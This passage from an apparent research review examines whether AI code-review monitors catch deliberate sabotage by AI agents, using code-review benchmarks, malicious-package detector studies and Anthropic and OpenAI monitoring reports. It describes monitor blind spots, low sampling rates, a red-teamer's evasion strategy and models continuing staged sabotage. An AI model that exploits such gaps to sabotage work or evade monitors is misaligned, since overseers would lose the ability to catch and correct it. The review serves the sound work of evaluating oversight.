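There is less evidence about leniency between related models. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred the output of similar models. They also cite a study that traced such preferences to predictability, because models gave higher scores to text they could predict more easily. If the same is true of code, a reviewer could be more lenient toward code in a familiar style. However, a model could prefer a text and still notice its flaws, and neither finding gives a detection rate.

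AI reviewers can also be too harsh. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a systematic tendency to judge correct code as faulty. A monitor could let some flawed code through and still raise many false alarms on sound code.

### AI review against human comments on recent changes

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared AI reviewers' comments on recent code changes with those of human reviewers. The benchmark has 350 pull requests from 65 open-source projects. Eight models reviewed a sample of 100, and another model judged whether each AI comment described the same problem as a human one.

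When the models received the changed lines and a short summary, they found 21% to 31% of the problems people had raised. The paper's abstract puts the minimum at 15%. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate, slightly ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over three versions of the test, 19% to 42% of the models' comments were fabricated, meaning they made false claims or referred to code the model hadn't received.

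Kumar took several steps to limit contamination:

- The pull requests came from the six months before the benchmark was fixed.
- The selection favoured projects with fewer stars on GitHub, which are less likely to be in training data.
- It also favoured projects with a copyleft licence.
- Kumar removed pull requests that closely resembled material from known benchmarks.

These steps make it less likely that the models remembered the human comments, but Kumar acknowledges that some of the pull requests may still have been in the models' training data. The projects are also public, so the models may have known the projects' older code. The low scores show that such knowledge wasn't enough for the models to reproduce what human reviewers noticed, but they don't show how much it helped.

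The 21% to 31% measures matches with human reviewers' comments, which also cover design and maintenance, so it isn't a detection rate for security flaws. Only one of the 350 pull requests was a security fix. Human reviewers also miss problems, so the judge didn't treat a correct AI comment as fabricated just because it matched no human comment. Kumar didn't have a second group of people review the same changes, and a competent human reviewer might also have matched only some of the original comments.

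The benchmark doesn't separate AI-written changes from human ones, and its selection probably favours human ones. Kumar excluded pull requests if more than 30% of the review comments came from AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found that AI agents had made about 72% of the review comments. Many such pull requests would fail Kumar's filter. Human comments that testers could use as an answer key are becoming harder to find for AI-written code.

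### Edits to a known codebase and wholly new code

Most of this evidence concerns edits to existing code. If an agent edits the export function in a billing program and removes the check on the user's permissions, the reviewer can see the check in the old version. It may also be able to read the rest of the program and run its tests. If the agent writes the whole program from scratch, there is no old version, and the reviewer has to work out from the task description that exports need a permission check.

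An earlier version can therefore partly replace memory, as the clean originals did in the OpenTitan competition. It's less clear how much of the surrounding code a reviewer should receive. All eight models in SWE-PRBench did worse overall when Kumar added more context to the changed lines. But Trębacz and colleagues found that access to the whole project helped GPT-5 find more critical problems with fewer false alarms. The results may differ because Kumar gave the models a fixed selection of at most about 2,500 tokens, while OpenAI's reviewer could search the project for what it needed and run the code.

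OpenAI's results, SWE-PRBench, and the correctness ratings that Khullar and colleagues collected all cover changes to existing projects. Improta and colleagues studied single functions with no project around them, as did Crupi and colleagues. None of these results shows how well a reviewer would check thousands of lines of new code whose parts depend on each other.

The repositories that Luo and colleagues generated are closer to that situation, but their flaws were planted, and the study included no human-written repositories for comparison.

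A new codebase also affects later reviews. Once the agent's billing program is in use, the monitor can compare each change with an earlier version. But if the monitor missed a flaw in the first version, this comparison won't reveal it, because the flaw is already in the baseline.

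## Do results on accidental flaws carry over to deliberate sabotage?

Results on accidental flaws probably carry over only partly to deliberate sabotage. Finding either requires understanding what the code does, so skill at one should help with the other. But accidental flaws follow common patterns, whereas a saboteur can choose a flaw that reviewers tend to miss. The closest large body of evidence on deliberate harm comes from malicious software packages. Detectors trained on older packages missed many newer malicious ones, but in one test a general-purpose language model caught almost all the malicious packages, most of which it couldn't have seen in training.

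### Why most of the evidence concerns accidents

CVE records, and the test sets that researchers build from them, mostly describe vulnerabilities that programmers introduced by accident.

Known sabotage by AI agents is too rare to fill a test set. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK. No real session reached the highest severity level, which covers cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. These figures exclude any sabotage the monitor missed, so sabotage may be more common than they suggest.

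Experiments have also found little sabotage. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in any model it tested. When it gave models work in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated situations that gave them a reason to sabotage their task. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, often because they took a goal or a role too far.

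Testers therefore have to stage most of their examples of sabotage, and a staged example may not resemble what a real saboteur would do.

### How sabotage differs from a mistake

A saboteur may expect a review and choose a flaw the reviewer is likely to miss, while an honest programmer's mistakes don't depend on who will review them. If a monitor finds 80% of buffer overflows but only 40% of timing errors, its detection rate will be 40% against a saboteur who introduces only timing errors.

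Sabotage need not involve a security flaw. Anthropic (2025) listed both code backdoors and deliberately poor safety research among the ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose an agent writes a script to compare two safety methods and deliberately leaves out the hardest test cases for one of them. The script runs without crashing and doesn't let an attacker in, but the company may adopt the worse method as a result. A vulnerability benchmark wouldn't contain a flaw like this.

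AI reviewers have a mixed record on scientific code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites one study in which they detected planted flaws in statistical work almost every time, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. In another study it cites, the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between scientific papers and their code. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but neither result suggests that a monitor could reliably pick out a subtly wrong experiment.

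Some skill at finding accidental flaws should still carry over to sabotage. The code is the same whether a programmer forgot a permission check or left it out on purpose, and a monitor can flag the missing check without knowing why it's missing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, warns that low-level sabotage of research "may look similar to innocent errors". That makes intent hard to prove, but it also means a reviewer good at finding errors will find some of the sabotage.

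Sabotage can leave clues that accidental flaws don't. For example, if someone asks an agent to speed up a report and it also changes the login code, the unrelated change is itself suspicious.

A monitor's memory of published flaws should help it less with new sabotage than with old accidents, because nobody has written about a flaw that an agent has just planted. A test on historical accidents may therefore overstate how often the monitor would catch sabotage, both because the code is familiar to it and because the flaws weren't designed to escape notice. Moving the test to private code would fix only the familiarity problem.

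### Malicious packages from later years

Programmers download much of their code as packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers upload packages that steal data or run harmful commands. Researchers have collected thousands of these malicious packages, so they can test detectors of deliberate harm on large samples.

Package detectors and code monitors share a basic difficulty, which is that the same operation can start a legitimate build script or an attack. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a gap between capability and intent in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*. They tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. Detection rates ranged from 44% to 99%, and precision from 50% to nearly 100%. The tool with the highest detection rate also flagged about 86% of the harmless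 packages.

To test detectors on newer attacks, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MalGuard*, trained five of them on PyPI packages from 2021 and 2022. They then tested them on 6,412 malicious packages from 2023 and 1,971 from 2024, with an equal number of popular harmless packages each time. One detector, EA4MP, uses a small language model, and the other four are conventional machine-learning methods. The false-positive rates in the last column were calculated from the published figures.

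| Detector | Detection rate: 2021–22, 2023, 2024 | Precision: 2021–22, 2023, 2024 | False-positive rate: 2021–22, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA4MP | 91%, 84%, 71% | 95%, 82%, 73% | 5%, 26% |
| Random forest | 82%, 59%, 52% | 97%, 90%, 73% | 2%, 20% |
| Neural network | 81%, 62%, 57% | 95%, 87%, 80% | 4%, 15% |
| XGBoost | 80%, 59%, 53% | 88%, 86%, 82% | 11%, 12% |
| Support vector machine | 80%, 49%, 51% | 89%, 83%, 75% | 10%, 17% |

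Detection rates were 20 to 30 points lower on the 2024 packages than on those from the training years. False alarms rose too, and EA4MP flagged about one in four harmless packages, up from one in 20. A company that chose its threshold on the older packages would have missed more attacks and had more warnings to check.

The newer malicious packages weren't simply harder to detect. When Gao and colleagues used packages from all four years together, the random forest found 98% of the malicious ones with 98.5% precision, although about 87% of them were from 2023 and 2024. But these scores may be too high, because attackers often publish the same code under many names, so copies may have been in both the training and test data. The detectors in the date test also had far fewer malicious packages to learn from, 1,281 in all.

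On npm, difficulty seems to explain more of the fall. One version of the SAP detector detected 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that attacks had become simpler over this period and so looked more like ordinary code. ProfMal was trained on more recent packages, but its detection rate also fell, from 90% to 66%. If outdated training data were the whole problem, that rate should have fallen less than it did.

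### Language models on packages they haven't seen

Most of these detectors learned to recognise attacks from labelled examples, whereas a code monitor is usually a general-purpose language model. Gao and colleagues tested one such model, GPT-3.5-turbo, by giving it a single example and asking it to classify 300 malicious and 300 harmless packages. It found 99.3% of the malicious ones with 99.0% precision. The model's training data ended in September 2021, and about 98% of the malicious packages in the collection date from 2022 or later, so it can't have memorised many of them. This is strong evidence that a model can recognise deliberate harm in code it has never seen.

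IntelGuard, one of the tools that Guo and colleagues tested on npm packages, also uses a language model. It detected more than 91% of the malicious packages in every period from 2021 onward. But it looks up similar past attacks in a database drawn from more than 8,000 threat reports, some of which may describe other packages from the same attackers. A sabotage monitor may not have such a database. SocketAI, another tool in the npm study, uses a language model to judge the code without one. When both tools used GPT-4.1 mini, IntelGuard detected 93.8% of the malicious packages and SocketAI detected 44.4%, each with a precision of about 98%.

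Guo and colleagues attribute the entire gap to how the two tools handle evidence. The database is probably only part of the reason, since SocketAI also reads at most 20 files per package and prompts the model to critique its own warnings. Guo and colleagues also had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description. But if records of past attacks account for much of the gap, sabotage monitors are at a disadvantage, because there are hardly any records of real sabotage by AI agents.

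*Trident* (2026) tested whether a system that uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview to detect malicious Windows programs relies on the model's memory of old malware. The researchers collected nearly 5,000 malicious programs from 2026, more than a year after the model's cutoff. The system performed about as well as it had on older programs, so memory doesn't seem to explain its success. However, the researchers used 4,307 of the new programs to generate fresh detection rules and only 589 to test them. They also had no new harmless programs, so they couldn't check whether false alarms would rise on new software.

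*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) describes less favourable results from earlier studies, in which models recognised threats but raised many false alarms.

### Detectors in daily use

Attacks are much rarer in daily use than in most tests. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning detector on 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days. On average, the detector found 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, so about 53% of the packages it flagged were malicious. Its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of harmless packages, and it flagged about 0.09%. A threshold can therefore keep close to its intended false-alarm rate on new code, at least within the same registry and over a few weeks.

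They also monitored 1,596 packages that a multinational software company uses, at a threshold that allowed a 10% false-positive rate. This produced only 1.24 false alarms a day because there were so few packages to check. An AI company whose agents write most of its code would have far more to review.

Gao and colleagues ran their own detector on 64,348 new PyPI packages over five weeks and found 113 malicious ones that nobody had reported. PyPI removed 109 of them. As with newly discovered vulnerabilities, neither trial gives a detection rate.

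Malicious packages are probably easier to recognise than sabotage by a capable agent. About 65% of those in the npm study both collected data from the victim's computer and sent it elsewhere, a combination that few harmless packages need. In 80% of the packages, the attackers hadn't tried to disguise the code. Guo and colleagues say this is because npm doesn't scan packages before publication, so simple attacks work. An agent inside an AI company may expect someone to read its code, and so may take more care to disguise sabotage.

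Attacks on trusted packages are a closer parallel. In one case, attackers altered event-stream, a package with 2 million downloads a week, to steal the keys to Bitcoin wallets. The harmful code was part of an otherwise useful program, as it would be in a sabotaged pull request.

### What Anthropic reports about its monitors

According to the risk report on Mythos Preview, in April 2026 people at Anthropic reviewed AI-written changes before they were merged into the company's shared code, and Claude Opus 4.6 also reviewed the pull requests. Claude looked for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and mismatches between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. This review mainly covered infrastructure code because research code less often reaches the main codebase, so an experiment with an error that isn't obvious could escape it altogether. Anthropic's description of the pull-request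 monitor doesn't include a detection rate.

Second, monitors read records of internal agents' actions and written reasoning. Anthropic tested these monitors much more thoroughly. The table shows results for the main monitor, which reads both the agent's instructions and its output. SHADE-Arena, Minimal-LinuxBench and MonitorBench are tests for AI monitors. In the first two, an agent pursues a hidden harmful goal alongside an ordinary task.

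| Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, agents with extended reasoning | 97% |
| SHADE-Arena, agents without extended reasoning | 94% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 runs in which the agent achieved the hidden goal | 93% |
| MonitorBench, 20 hard cases with three runs each | 87% |
| Synthetic records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Records that staff created in an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
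| Real internal records, chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The monitor caught most of the staged attacks while flagging little ordinary work. But it could read the agents' reasoning, so it may have caught some attacks because the agent revealed its plan, without having to find a flaw in the code. Only one set of suspicious records came from real work. It had seven records, so the monitor's true detection rate on such records could be anywhere from 36% to 92%. The results don't separate familiar code from unfamiliar code.

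A second monitor, which reads only the agent's output, flagged conversations with all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly, for example by deleting data or breaking code. This was an easy test because the models had not been trained to hide what they did. The same monitor flagged 72% of synthetic examples of an agent's private reasoning.

Anthropic reports that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking its monitoring system and found one strategy that the main monitor almost never flagged, although the company considers Mythos Preview unlikely to find and use such weaknesses. It rates monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection against code backdoors but weak protection against poor work spread thinly across many research tasks.

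A flag also doesn't guarantee that a person will look at what was flagged. A second stage discards 95% of what the main monitor flags. When Anthropic mixed the five records from its internal exercise into a day's traffic, four reached the end of the process. The monitors flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the later stages didn't pass them on to a researcher.

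By August the main monitor used the newer Opus 4.8, according to rud.is. It sampled 25% of the important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. At the 0.2% rate, even a perfect monitor would miss 499 of every 500 isolated harmful actions. In one incident, an agent outside the monitoring system deleted many jobs, and staff learned of it only from the damage. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

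### What outsiders can conclude

OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that might have gone unnoticed. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that employees may report only the obvious cases, so this result doesn't establish a detection rate of 100%. It concludes that outsiders can't judge how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring works. GovAI also criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. The test with five records is a partial exception, but it is too small to be conclusive.

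GovAI recommends that companies make their staged attacks resemble real ones, because detection rates are informative only if they do. The surrounding code should be realistic too, since a company's private code will be less familiar to the monitor than a famous public project.

A search of published work up to December 2026 found no test of a sabotage monitor that varies only how familiar the code is. The studies of malicious packages vary the attacks as well as the dates. The companies' tests vary the type of attack and the version of the monitor. The OpenTitan experiment came closer, because it showed reviewers the same deliberately planted flaws before and after rewriting, but they could consult the original design.

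Such a test might not show an advantage for familiar code, since familiarity could also hurt if a reviewer relies on its memory of the original and misses a change.
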